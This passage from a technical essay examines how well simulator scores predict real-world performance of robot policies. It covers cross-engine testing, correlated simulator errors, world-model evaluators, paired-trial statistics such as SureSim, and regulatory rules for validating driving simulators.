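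Ten kicks from a single run are a small sample, and four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. Eaton also ran the kicks more slowly on the robot, which made them more likely to work. The two simulators may have shared an error. One successful kick ended with a wobble on the robot, and Eaton suspects that the real floor's friction differed from the values in both simulators.

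### From a fast engine to MuJoCo

In *Humanoid-Gym*, Gu, Wang and Chen (2024) released software that lets other researchers follow the same sequence. They trained walking policies on 8,192 simulated robots at a time in Isaac Gym, tested them in MuJoCo on flat and uneven ground, and then ran them on two humanoids, 1.2 and 1.65 meters tall. The policies walked in both simulators and on both robots. The paper gives no success rates and describes no policy that failed in MuJoCo, so it does not show how well the MuJoCo test separates good policies from bad ones.

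The researchers had also adjusted MuJoCo to match their robots. They compared real and simulated leg swings, and found that knee and ankle movements during walking were closer to reality in MuJoCo than in Isaac Gym. They suggest that people without a robot can therefore validate policies in MuJoCo. This is reasonable for the robots they measured, but anyone using a different robot would have to repeat the measurements. Leg swings also mostly test motors and joints rather than contact with the floor.

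*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much success rates drop when policies move between simulators. The researchers trained the Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate 14 human motions, and counted an attempt as failed if the average position error of its body parts ever exceeded half a meter. The table gives the success rates.

| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
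|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Every policy did almost perfectly in its own simulator and much worse in the others. The drops in performance are probably larger than most teams would see, because these policies were trained without randomized parameters. The choice of second simulator also matters a lot. A policy trained in Genesis would do fairly well in Isaac Sim but be nearly useless in Isaac Gym, although Nvidia makes both.

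The table cannot show which of these tests best predicts performance on the physical G1. Lei and colleagues ran policies on the robot and report that all of them worked, but they had trained those policies in several engines with randomized parameters, and the paper gives no success rates for them.

Other policies perform almost as well in a second engine. *UniLab* (2026) transferred policies in both directions between two engines, and the average error in body position changed by at most 3 millimeters for a dance and 19 millimeters for a wall flip. This may mean that the policies are robust, or that the two engines make similar errors.

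### Robot swarms and a stand-in for reality

A second simulator can also replace the real world in an experiment. Ligot and Birattari (2018) call such a simulator a *pseudo-reality* in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*. They study swarms of e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots that work together on tasks such as gathering in one place or bringing virtual items to a nest.

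Earlier experiments had compared two ways of designing the robots' control software in simulation. EvoStick evolves a neural network, while Vanilla combines behaviors that people wrote in advance. EvoStick did better in simulation, but Vanilla did better on real robots. By trial and error, Ligot and Birattari found a second simulation model that reproduced both the drop in performance and the reversed ranking. It ran in the same program as the model used for design and differed only in noise:

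| Source of noise | Design model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speeds | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Light sensors | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Chance of failing to locate a neighbor | 85% | 90% |

The second model was chosen because it reproduced the known results, so matching them does not show that it can predict new ones. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) tested it on 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies. All of the controllers had been designed in the original model and tested on real robots. The table shows the median prediction error as a percentage of the real score, calculated from the squared errors in the paper.

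| Controllers | Error in the design model | Error in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 51% |
| Evolved neural networks | 510% | 100% |
| Combined from prewritten behaviors | 32% | 30% |
| Designed by people | 28% | 24% |

An error of 510 percent means the design model predicted about six times the real score. The second model greatly reduced this error but made little difference for the other controllers, which had much less freedom to adapt to the details of the design model.

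Taking the median score from 50 models with random noise levels gave an error of 54 percent, almost as good as the 51 percent from the hand-chosen second model, so choosing that model by hand was not essential.

The second model was less useful for deciding which of two controllers was better. Its ranking was correct for 54 percent of pairs, compared with 47 percent for the design model. Its accuracy was 67 percent when the two controllers came from different families, such as a neural network and a human design, and 46 percent when they came from the same family.

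### Overfitting or a simulator that is too simple

Researchers often attribute a drop in performance to an overly simple simulator. If so, the second model might have predicted better because it was more realistic, and controllers designed in it should have done better on real robots. Ligot and Birattari tested this by designing 80 new controllers, half in each model, and running them on 20 e-pucks. They designed the controllers with EvoStick and Chocolate, an improved version of Vanilla.

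| Design method | Loss on robots after design in the original model | Loss after design in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| EvoStick | 81% | 86% |
| Chocolate | 29% | 25% |

The differences between the two columns are within the margin of error. The second model had predicted real scores better, but designing controllers in it gave no advantage. Its predictions had therefore been better at least partly because the search had never optimized for it. Once EvoStick designed controllers in it, its scores became as misleading as the original model's.

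In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, the same researchers also showed that performance can drop even when the second model is no more complex than the first. They compared the effect to overfitting in machine learning.

Simulator accuracy still matters, because a controller could fit a perfectly accurate simulator as closely as possible and lose nothing. But the swarm results show that the loss also depends on how freely the search can adapt to the simulator's errors. With the same design model, EvoStick lost almost three times as large a share of its score as Chocolate.

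The two models also share the program's code for movement and collisions, so comparing them cannot expose an error in that code. Such errors may partly explain why the second model was still off by 100 percent for neural networks. The review *Towards applied swarm robotics* describes pseudo-reality as a partial remedy that cannot guarantee how real robots will behave.

### How much correlated errors hide

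In the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 gaits, the winner scored about 96 in its own simulator and 73 in reality. Suppose the engineer tests it in a second simulator whose errors are equally large on average, and let ρ be the correlation between the two simulators' errors. If S is the winner's score in the first simulator and R its real score, the second simulator is expected to report

$$R+\rho\,(S-R).$$

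If the simulators' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the gait scores about 73 in the second simulator, which is correct on average. With a correlation of 0.8, it scores 73 + 0.8 × 23, or about 91. The engineer sees a loss of only 5 points and may conclude that the gait transfers well, although it will lose 23 points on the robot. In general, the test exposes only a fraction 1 − ρ of the value gap.

The engineer cannot find ρ by comparing the two simulators on more gaits. If both add 20 points to a gait in which the robot's feet slide, they give the same scores as they would if the gait really were 20 points better. To separate shared error from real quality, the engineer needs measurements from outside both simulators.

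### Which errors engines share

Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared three engines with recordings of 550 real tosses of a 10-centimeter acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They adjusted each engine's friction, stiffness and damping to fit the recordings as well as possible, so the remaining errors come largely from the engines' contact models and not from poorly chosen settings.

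| Engine | Position error (share of cube width) | Rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |

The real friction coefficient, measured by tilting the surface, was 0.18. Each engine needed a different value to fit the tosses, presumably because the value compensated for other errors in that engine's contact model.

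Some errors occurred in only one engine. In MuJoCo, impacts were softer and lasted longer, and the cube sank further into the table. In both Drake and Bullet, the cube bounced too little, so it sometimes slid along the table where the real cube bounced and landed on another face. All three engines reproduced some tosses badly, often ones in which an edge or corner of the cube struck the table.

The researchers also used 22 recorded jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, to test Drake and MuJoCo. Both reproduced the main motion during landing well. But when Cassie landed on the back of its feet, both made the robot twist too much, whatever the contact settings. Acosta and colleagues suggest that a real foot resists twisting because it touches the ground over an area, while both engines treat contact as a set of points. A policy that benefited from this extra twist could pass in both engines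 and fail on the robot.

For testing a policy trained in Bullet, MuJoCo might be a more informative second engine than Drake, even though Drake fits the cube tosses better. Drake would reproduce Bullet's weak bounce, whereas MuJoCo's errors, though larger overall, are more likely to differ from Bullet's.

Engineers can also introduce shared errors themselves. Lei and colleagues' software gives every engine the same description of the robot, including its masses, friction and motor settings, and calculates rewards the same way for all of them. This makes comparisons fair, but if the description gets the mass of a leg wrong, every engine will use the wrong mass. Leaving an effect out of both simulators causes the same problem. Lenovo's faulty policy did best in the second simulator, which evidently did not reproduce the six-legged robot's sticking joints either.

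### How a second simulator joins the training loop

In the gait example, the second simulator's score is unbiased only if the engineer has not used that simulator to choose the gait. Suppose the engineer repeats the search several times, each with 1,000 new gaits, and tests each winner in the second simulator, whose errors are unrelated to the first's. If the engineer then keeps the winner that scores highest there, that score is no longer unbiased.

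| Searches | Score in the second simulator | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 73 |
| 10 | 92 | 80 |
| 100 | 104 | 84 |

The second simulator helps the engineer find a better gait, but its score becomes a less reliable forecast because the selection effect now acts on its errors too. The score is about 12 points too high after ten searches and about 20 points too high after a hundred. A third simulator with unrelated errors, used only once at the end, would give a score of about 80 after ten searches or 84 after a hundred.

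The same thing happens without an explicit contest. An engineer may test a policy in MuJoCo, see the robot fall, change the reward and retrain until a policy passes. Training never runs in MuJoCo, but the engineer uses MuJoCo's results to choose which policy to keep.

Lei and colleagues trained a policy only in Isaac Sim, and it succeeded in 60 percent of attempts in Genesis and 4 percent in MuJoCo. When they added Genesis to the training, success rose to 100 percent in Genesis but only to 10 percent in MuJoCo, which was still not used in training. The perfect score in Genesis reflected training there much more than a general ability to cope with new physics.

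Training in several engines can still produce better policies. A policy trained in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis together succeeded in 56 percent of MuJoCo attempts, compared with 50 percent for the best policy trained in a single engine. Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller worst-case gap than any single one, but it assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than every engine in it. That assumption fails if, for example, the engines' friction coefficients are 0.5 and 0.6 and the real one is 0.3, because every mixture of the two is at least as far from 0.3 as 0.5 is.

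Adjusting the second simulator can also make its test less independent. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) ran a policy for a four-legged robot in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. The robot's body swung from side to side in Isaac Gym, while its feet slid in MuJoCo even when it stood still. Raising a friction setting in MuJoCo almost stopped the sliding and made the robot appear to follow commands more smoothly. According to the paper, this improvement came from unrealistic grip and did not show that the policy was robust. Gu and colleagues also adjusted MuJoCo, but they matched it to measurements of their robots. If an engineer adjusts a simulator until the policy does well, a good score in that simulator is no longer evidence about the policy.

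### Simulator lock-in

Building and maintaining a second simulator takes a lot of work. Morgenstein and colleagues, at the company that makes the Apollo humanoid, call the simulator that a team has calibrated to its hardware a "validation sim". It often has to support training, reproduce the robot's behavior accurately and connect to the software that runs on the robot. Once a team has a simulator that does all this, adding another is often too much work, a problem the researchers call "simulator lock-in".

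They worry that lock-in restricts the research a team can do. Lock-in also affects the team's evidence. If engineers train, adjust and compare every policy in the same validation simulator, they will tend over time to keep the reward settings and gaits that suit that simulator's remaining errors. The effort of adding another simulator also makes them less likely to check their results in one.

Morgenstein and colleagues propose a way to use more than one simulator without calibrating each to the robot. For Apollo, they first trained a walking policy in Isaac Lab on a simplified robot with no joint friction, delays or torque limits. Alongside the policy, they trained a network to predict the robot's next pose. They then trained a new policy in MuJoCo, their validation simulator, rewarding it for following those poses, and ran it on the physical robot.

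Apollo's final policy trained in MuJoCo, so its score there does not independently test the policy that runs on the robot. The MuJoCo stage does test the movements learned earlier in Isaac Lab, since a movement that needs unlimited torque would be hard to imitate with realistic motors. In contrast, Eaton moved each kick from V-REP to Webots unchanged, so Webots tested the same behavior that had been selected in V-REP.

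The MuJoCo score is still informative because the team matched the simulator to hardware. But *Physical AI* cautions that agreement between a simulator and reality holds only for the policies and conditions in which it was measured. A new policy may move Apollo in ways the earlier comparisons did not cover, and in this sequence only the run on the physical robot can show whether MuJoCo simulates those movements accurately.

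## Manipulation policies checked against real trials

A robot arm bolted to a table is much easier to test on hardware than a walking humanoid. In 2025 and 2026, several groups therefore ran manipulation policies both in simulators and in real trials. Most of these policies had learned by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task many times, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the recorded actions. In its simplest form, training minimizes

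$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \pi_\theta(o_k)-a_k\rVert^2,$$

where o_k is a recorded observation, a_k is the demonstrator's action at that moment, and π_θ(o_k) is the policy's action. The formula contains no simulated score. A simulator's errors may still raise or lower the score of such a policy, but training has not favored the errors that raise it.

The value gaps of these policies are therefore often small or negative. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy trained only on real demonstrations put away a bowl and a spoon in every real trial, but in only 80 percent of simulated ones. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt two real tasks in a simulator, where the success rates of three policies were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than on the robot. Policies that learned from real camera images may do worse on rendered ones. In contrast, with the gaits that Mouret and colleagues selected by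 simulated distance, a four-legged robot went three times as far in simulation as in reality.

### Three benchmarks and one set of robot trials

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) tested whether three simulated benchmarks rank policies as real trials do. The researchers used five vision-language-action models that had learned from demonstrations: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and two versions of Nvidia's GR00T. For tasks they had to build in a simulator, they recorded new demonstrations there by remote control and fine-tuned every policy on the same recordings.

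The policies attempted nine tabletop tasks under four kinds of change: the scene's appearance, the object layout, the instruction's wording, and the objects themselves. Each policy had 20 simulated and 5 real rollouts per task and kind of change, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If d_i is the difference between policy i's two ranks and there are m policies without ties,

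$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. When the scene's appearance changed, for example, the newer GR00T ranked first on the robot but fourth in the benchmark VLA-Arena, while π0-FAST ranked last on the robot but second in VLA-Arena. The five policies' ranks differed by 3, 3, 1, 1 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 20, which for five policies gives a correlation of zero.

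| What changed | SIMPLER | VLA-Arena | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Layout | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Wording | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Objects | not available | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.400 | 0.575 | 0.700 |

These figures are less precise than they look. A random ordering of five policies reaches a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. Averaging over four kinds of change makes a high correlation by chance less likely, but all four use the same five policies. Each real success rate in these rankings comes from about 45 rollouts, so a rate near one half has a 95 percent margin of about ±15 points. The paper warns against treating its results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

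The researchers also compared which kinds of change made the policies fail. For each policy, they scaled the drop in success so that the least harmful kind of change scored 0 and the most harmful scored 1. On the robot, new objects did the most harm (an average of 1.00), followed by layout (0.68), wording (0.24) and appearance (0.01). The order was the same in REALM (1.00, 0.64, 0.47 and 0.00). In VLA-Arena, layout did the most harm (1.00) and new objects did much less (0.30). A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might spend months collecting demonstrations with new layouts when the robot's main weakness was unfamiliar objects.

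### Light and heavy fine-tuning

REALM's results matched the real robot's more closely after the researchers fine-tuned the policies on a few demonstrations recorded in the simulator. The average rank correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and the average error in the figures for harm fell from 0.110 to 0.041. Success rates did not always rise, and the π models got worse at stacking cubes. According to the paper, a little fine-tuning gets a policy used to the simulator, so its failures there depend more on its abilities and less on the unfamiliar setting.

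Fine-tuning on five demonstrations per task improved the agreement between simulation and the real robot, and ten gave the best agreement. With 20, the ranking of the policies was still reasonable, but the simulated drop in performance from each kind of change matched the real drop less well than with no fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the policies overfitting to simple simulated tasks and responding less to changes such as new wording. Imitation alone can therefore fit a policy to a simulator closely enough to hide its real weaknesses, even though nothing in training rewards a high simulated score. The researchers used the same real trials to compare amounts of fine-tuning and to measure agreement, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

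### Why one study finds weak agreement and another strong

In *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) present PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, software that estimates from video how far a robot has progressed through its task. They applied it to nine models that appear on both the simulation and real-robot leaderboards of the RoboDojo benchmark. The rank correlation between the leaderboards was 0.58 for success rate and only 0.18 for the furthest progress reached. They conclude that simulated performance cannot represent real performance.

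The benchmark's design explains much of this. In *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each model learned from simulated demonstrations for the simulated tasks and from separate real demonstrations for the real ones. A model's entries on the two leaderboards are therefore different trained policies with the same architecture. The correlation between the leaderboards shows whether models that learn well from simulated demonstrations also learn well from real ones, but the value gap of any single policy remains unknown.

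RoboDojo also has different tasks in simulation (42) and on real robots (18), which its designers did not match one to one. Liu, Shen and colleagues found six real tasks with goals comparable to those of simulated tasks. The policies did much worse on real robots than in simulation at hanging mugs, inserting tubes and sorting objects, which the researchers attribute to precise alignment and complex contact. But five of the six real tasks used a different type of arm from the one used in all the simulated tasks, so the comparison also includes a change of robot.

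Finally, nearly all the policies failed in nearly every trial. The best success rate was 8.8 percent in simulation and 12.8 percent on the robots, where human operators succeeded every time. Most models succeeded in less than 5 percent of trials, so a few lucky attempts can change their ranking. One model, InternVLA-A1, ranked second on the robots by success rate but near the bottom in simulation. Excluding it raises the correlation from 0.58 to about 0.84.

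Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, found strong agreement between policies' scores in simulation and on a real robot. Their simulator is a world model, trained for each task on about 600 recordings of a real two-armed robot at play. They trained four kinds of policy on real demonstrations and ran each one in the world model and on the robot, from 20 matched starting positions per task. On all four tasks, policies that scored higher in the world model also tended to score higher on the robot, though the world model's scores were slightly too high on three of the tasks.

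Unlike RoboDojo, this study tested the same trained policy in both places. It also included policies saved partway through training, which widened the range of ability. That range has a large effect on any correlation. If real scores have a standard deviation of σ_R across policies, and the simulator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of σ_E, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2}}.$$

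If a simulator's scores are off by 10 points, their correlation with real scores is 0.95 for policies whose real scores vary by 30 points, but only 0.45 for policies whose real scores vary by 5. A high correlation may therefore reflect a varied group of policies as much as an accurate simulator. Choosing between two good policies requires a more accurate simulator than telling a good policy from a half-trained one.

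Several other strong results depend on very few policies. *DREAM* reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 from three policies. Three pairs of unrelated scores would correlate at 0.98 or higher about 6 percent of the time. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulation against one real task with three policies. Two succeeded in both simulation and reality, and the third failed in both.

### World models as evaluators

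A world model is an attractive evaluator because nobody has to build the scene by hand. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in a video model, used GPT-4o to judge success, and compared the scores with those on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real trials. The rank correlation was 0.970, and the comparison took 100 hours of computing on a high-end GPU. Eight policies is a small sample, but chance alone would almost never produce such close agreement.

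An evaluator can agree closely with real trials on average and still be wrong about single rollouts. In one example from *WMPO*, the robot had to fit a square piece onto a stick. The world model's video was accurate until the last moment, but it did not show the piece getting stuck. An evaluator that makes this kind of mistake can count a failure as a success, even though nearly every frame is right.

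Wang and colleagues drew their starting positions from the range on which the world model had trained, so their results show how well it predicts scores in familiar situations.

Their study also tested policies trained on demonstrations that people gave inside the world model, steering the simulated robot while watching the generated video. The policies then attempted the tasks outside the world model, mostly on the real robot. One type of policy averaged 87.9 percent of the maximum score after training on these demonstrations and 90.3 percent after training on real ones. A second type scored 76.2 and 73.6 percent, but π0.5 scored 73.1 and 88.8 percent. Most of the skill transferred, probably because the demonstrators were trying to do the task properly and had no reason to search for flaws in the video model.

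### Whether the correlation survives optimization

Engineers may treat a correlation measured on imitation policies as a reason to optimize against the simulator, which is risky. In the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 gaits, the correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.71 across all the gaits, about the same as REALM's average rank correlation. Yet the gait with the highest simulated score gets 96 points in the simulator and 73 in reality. Among the top 1 percent of gaits by simulated score, the correlation falls to about 0.3, because their simulated scores are so close together that their order depends largely on error.

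That example assumes errors of ordinary size. Reinforcement learning may find behaviors such as vibrating a gripper or forcing a can through the wall of a basket. Demonstrators do not do these things, so comparing imitation policies provides little evidence of how the simulator scores them.

A direct test would measure how well a benchmark's scores correlate with real results before and after policies train against those scores. The closest evidence comes from other settings. Kadian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 for navigation agents trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator that tested them. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues saw a growing mismatch while training arm policies in a video model. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports that the policy's success rate declined in a reproduction of VLAW, a method that trains policies partly on generated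 rollouts. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, calls the general problem "model exploitation".

These cases differ in too many ways to predict how far REALM's 0.875 would fall. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) notes that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn gains on a simulated measure into real ones.

A simulator's errors should do less harm when it is used only to choose among saved versions of a policy. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) followed imitation policies through training and found that simulated and real success generally rose and fell together. One policy that packed toys peaked after 5,000 training steps in both settings and had clearly declined by 7,000. The paper recommends using the simulator to decide which saved versions to try on the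 robot. Successive versions behave similarly, so the simulator's errors probably affect them in similar ways and have limited influence on the choice.

Many teams adjust their methods to raise the same score on a public leaderboard, so Chen, Chen and colleagues also run submitted policies on hidden layouts. Like other held-out tests, this can show that a policy was tuned to the published layouts, but not that it exploits the physics code.

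### How many real trials a comparison needs

Real trials measure a policy's real-world success rate directly, but they are slow. Badithela and colleagues note that most studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials. If a policy succeeds in all 10 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate still runs from 69 to 100 percent. Reliably distinguishing a policy with a 50 percent success rate from one with a 60 percent success rate takes nearly 400 trials of each.

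Trial conditions can also favor one policy by accident. RoboDojo's operators restore each starting layout by overlaying a stored image on the live camera view. Three evaluators then score every recording without knowing which policy produced it. These precautions reduce bias between policies, but they cannot make up for a small number of trials.

### Correcting many simulations with a few paired trials

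Badithela and colleagues published their paired-trial method, SureSim, in October 2025. It uses *prediction-powered inference*, a general statistical technique for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few accurate measurements.

The engineer first decides which scenes the estimate should cover, such as a range of objects and starting positions, and draws scenes at random from that range. In n of them, the policy runs both on the robot and in a simulated copy. In another N scenes, it runs only in simulation. If Y_i is the real result in scene i and f_i the simulated one, the estimate of the real score is

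$$\hat\mu=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N}f_j}_{\text{extra simulations}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)}_{\text{correction}}.$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 55 percent of 40 real trials and in 80 percent of the 40 matching simulations. In 1,000 further simulations, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. The correction is 55 − 80 = −25 points, so the estimate is 82 − 25 = 57 percent. SureSim's main version averages all 1,040 simulations before applying the correction and also gives 57 percent.

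The estimate is correct on average because the simulator's bias appears once in each term, with opposite signs. Its precision depends on how well simulation predicts individual trials:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

More simulations shrink only the second term. The first shrinks only with more real trials or closer agreement within pairs. Using this formula, the 40 pairs in the example could give quite different margins:

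| Method and agreement within pairs | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| The 40 real trials alone | ±15 points |
| SureSim, if the simulation succeeds wherever the robot does | ±14 points |
| SureSim, if the paired results are unrelated | ±20 points |

Even in the best case, 1,000 simulations improve the margin by only about 2 points before rounding, because the simulator also reports success in ten scenes where the robot fails. If the paired results are unrelated, the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator.

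### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested two imitation policies on a robot arm and gave partial credit for grasping an object without placing it correctly. The first policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on many other objects. The second was π0, fine-tuned on 40 demonstrations for each of seven objects. To make the simulated results steadier, they averaged 20 rollouts from slightly different positions around each real starting point. Each estimate used 60 paired results and up to 700 or 2,100 extra simulations.

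| Test | Average real score | Average simulated score | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

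The savings measure how many more real trials a method without simulation would need for an equally narrow interval. For the tomato policy, the variances alone suggest a saving of nearly half. The actual saving was smaller, partly because the method guarantees its interval for small samples without assuming a bell curve.

In the last test, simulation did not help. The policy almost always succeeded on the robot, so there was little variation to predict, and the simulator did not predict the few poor results. The differences between paired simulated and real scores varied twice as much as the real scores did. The simulated and real averages were only 5 points apart, so a simulator can be nearly right about a policy's overall score and still not help narrow the interval.

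The researchers also adjusted the simulated lighting until the policies did as well as possible. In an ordinary simulated test, this would bias the score upward. SureSim corrects for this bias because it uses the same lighting in the paired and the extra simulations.

The choice of extra scenes is a weaker point, because the guarantee requires them to come from the same range as the paired scenes. The paired scenes used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra scenes used objects from an online library. In the four-position test, π0's simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired scenes and 0.772 on the extra ones. If the library objects were harder, the estimate of about 0.78 is too low for the toy objects, on which the robot scored 0.825. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a large collection of real objects with matching digital models.

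### Exploits and rare failures

SureSim's guarantee holds even when the simulator is inaccurate, as long as scores lie between fixed limits and the scenes are independent random draws from the intended range. The interval therefore stays valid for a policy that exploits the simulator. If a policy succeeds in every simulation by exploiting a contact error and fails in every real trial, the correction is −100 points and the estimate is zero. An exploit that works in only some scenes makes the paired differences vary more, which widens the interval.

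The engineer loses this protection by using the same paired trials to choose the policy. Suppose 20 policies are equally good and each estimate has an independent standard error of 7 points. The highest estimate will be about 13 points too high on average. Selection now favors policies that were lucky in the real trials, and running new real trials of the chosen policy removes this bias.

Rare failures are harder to detect. If a policy drops an object in 1 percent of scenes, there is a 67 percent chance that 40 real trials will include no drops. The extra simulations can reveal the problem only if the simulator reproduces its cause, and a structural error may prevent that in every scene. The interval is still valid because it is wide enough to include a small failure rate, but it cannot distinguish a rate of zero from 1 percent.

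After 60 real trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 5 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the failure rate is an average over the chosen range of scenes, and every failure counts equally, whether the robot drops a sponge or a knife.

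## What official rules accept as evidence from a simulator

Proving that failures are rare takes far more testing for cars than for robot arms. To be 95 percent confident that an automated car injures someone less than once per 10 million kilometers, a manufacturer would have to drive about 30 million kilometers without an injury. It might have to repeat the test after a major software change. Regulators therefore accept simulated tests as part of the evidence, provided the manufacturer first shows that the simulator is credible.

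### Which driving rules apply now

The European Union's main text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), under which authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III covers simulated evidence. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added tests for cars that park themselves but left Part 4 unchanged.

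The United Nations has newer rules that are not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them in June 2026, in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries under the treaty on mutual recognition of vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent it to them on 30 July, and unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it takes effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The other text is a global technical regulation, and *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country must still decide how to bring it into national law.

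UN Regulation No. 171, which is already in force, covers driver assistance, where a human driver remains responsible. It has its own annex on simulated tests and is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

### Verification, calibration and validation

These rules define three kinds of work on a simulator, which a braking test can illustrate. A car that brakes from speed v with constant deceleration a travels

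$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. From 20 meters per second, with a deceleration of 8 meters per second squared, that is 25 meters.

*Verification* means checking how closely a simulator follows its own specifications and mathematical models. If the simulator uses the simple Euler method with steps of 0.1 seconds, it calculates 26 meters instead of the exact 25. Engineers can find this error without a real car because they know the exact answer to the equation.

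*Calibration* means adjusting the simulator's parameters to better match a reference, usually a set of measurements. If the real car needs 27 meters to stop, the engineer lowers the simulated deceleration to 7.4 m/s².

*Validation* means determining how accurately the simulator represents the real world for its intended uses. With a deceleration of 7.4, the formula predicts a stopping distance of 61 meters from 30 meters per second. If the real car needs 66 meters because its brakes lose force as they heat up, validation would reveal a 5-meter error. A test at 20 meters per second would have missed this error because the engineer chose the deceleration to match the car's stopping distance at that speed.

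Validation therefore needs data that calibration did not use. Suppose an engineer fits p parameters of a linear model to n measurements whose random errors have variance σ². Even if the model's equations are correct, the expected squared mismatch is

$$\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac{p}{n}\Big)\ \text{on the tuning data},\qquad \sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{p}{n}\Big)\ \text{on new measurements of the same kind}.$$

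With 5 parameters and 10 measurements, the mismatch is three times as large on the new data as on the data used for fitting. The selection effect described for policies also applies to parameter values. Wrong equations make this worse, because fitting can give a parameter a false value that hides the error, as probably happened with the friction coefficients fitted to the cube tosses.

Part 4 requires manufacturers to document their calibration procedures and validation data, but it does not require the two to use different data. In its 2024 guide to the regulation, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) recommends that manufacturers record what they used each data set for, which would at least let an authority notice any overlap. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on computational models for medical devices separates the two more firmly, classing agreement with the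 tuning data as calibration evidence rather than validation.

### What a manufacturer must show

Under Part 4, a manufacturer has to complete roughly these steps before its simulated results count:

1. State what the simulator is for, what it leaves out, and how much disagreement with reality the test can tolerate.
2. Rate how serious a simulator error would be, given the possible harm to people and the influence of the simulated results on the driving system.
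3. Store every version of the simulator that produced evidence, trace each result to its version, and show that the staff have suitable training.
4. Document the data behind the simulator, including its quality and coverage.
5. Verify the code. This includes estimating numerical errors, finding the most influential parameters, and searching widely for inputs that make the models unstable or unrealistic.
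6. Validate the simulator in scenarios that cover the intended operating conditions as fully as possible. The manufacturer compares simulated and real quantities, such as positions, speeds, detection rates and the moment when braking starts, and shows that they agree within its stated limits.
7. Estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and equations, calculate its effect on the results, and add a safety margin where needed.

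The result is an "envelope", the regulation's term for the range of conditions in which the simulator can support an approval. It might include dry and wet roads at up to 60 kilometers per hour but exclude snow. The manufacturer submits the evidence to the authority in a "simulation handbook".

Two of these requirements could expose structural errors. The regulation comes closest to deliberately looking for exploitable faults in step 5, which requires a search for unrealistic behavior. Step 7 requires the manufacturer to quantify the uncertainty from its modeling assumptions, for example by comparing different modeling approaches where possible. That comparison is a form of testing in a second simulator, so it can miss errors that both approaches share.

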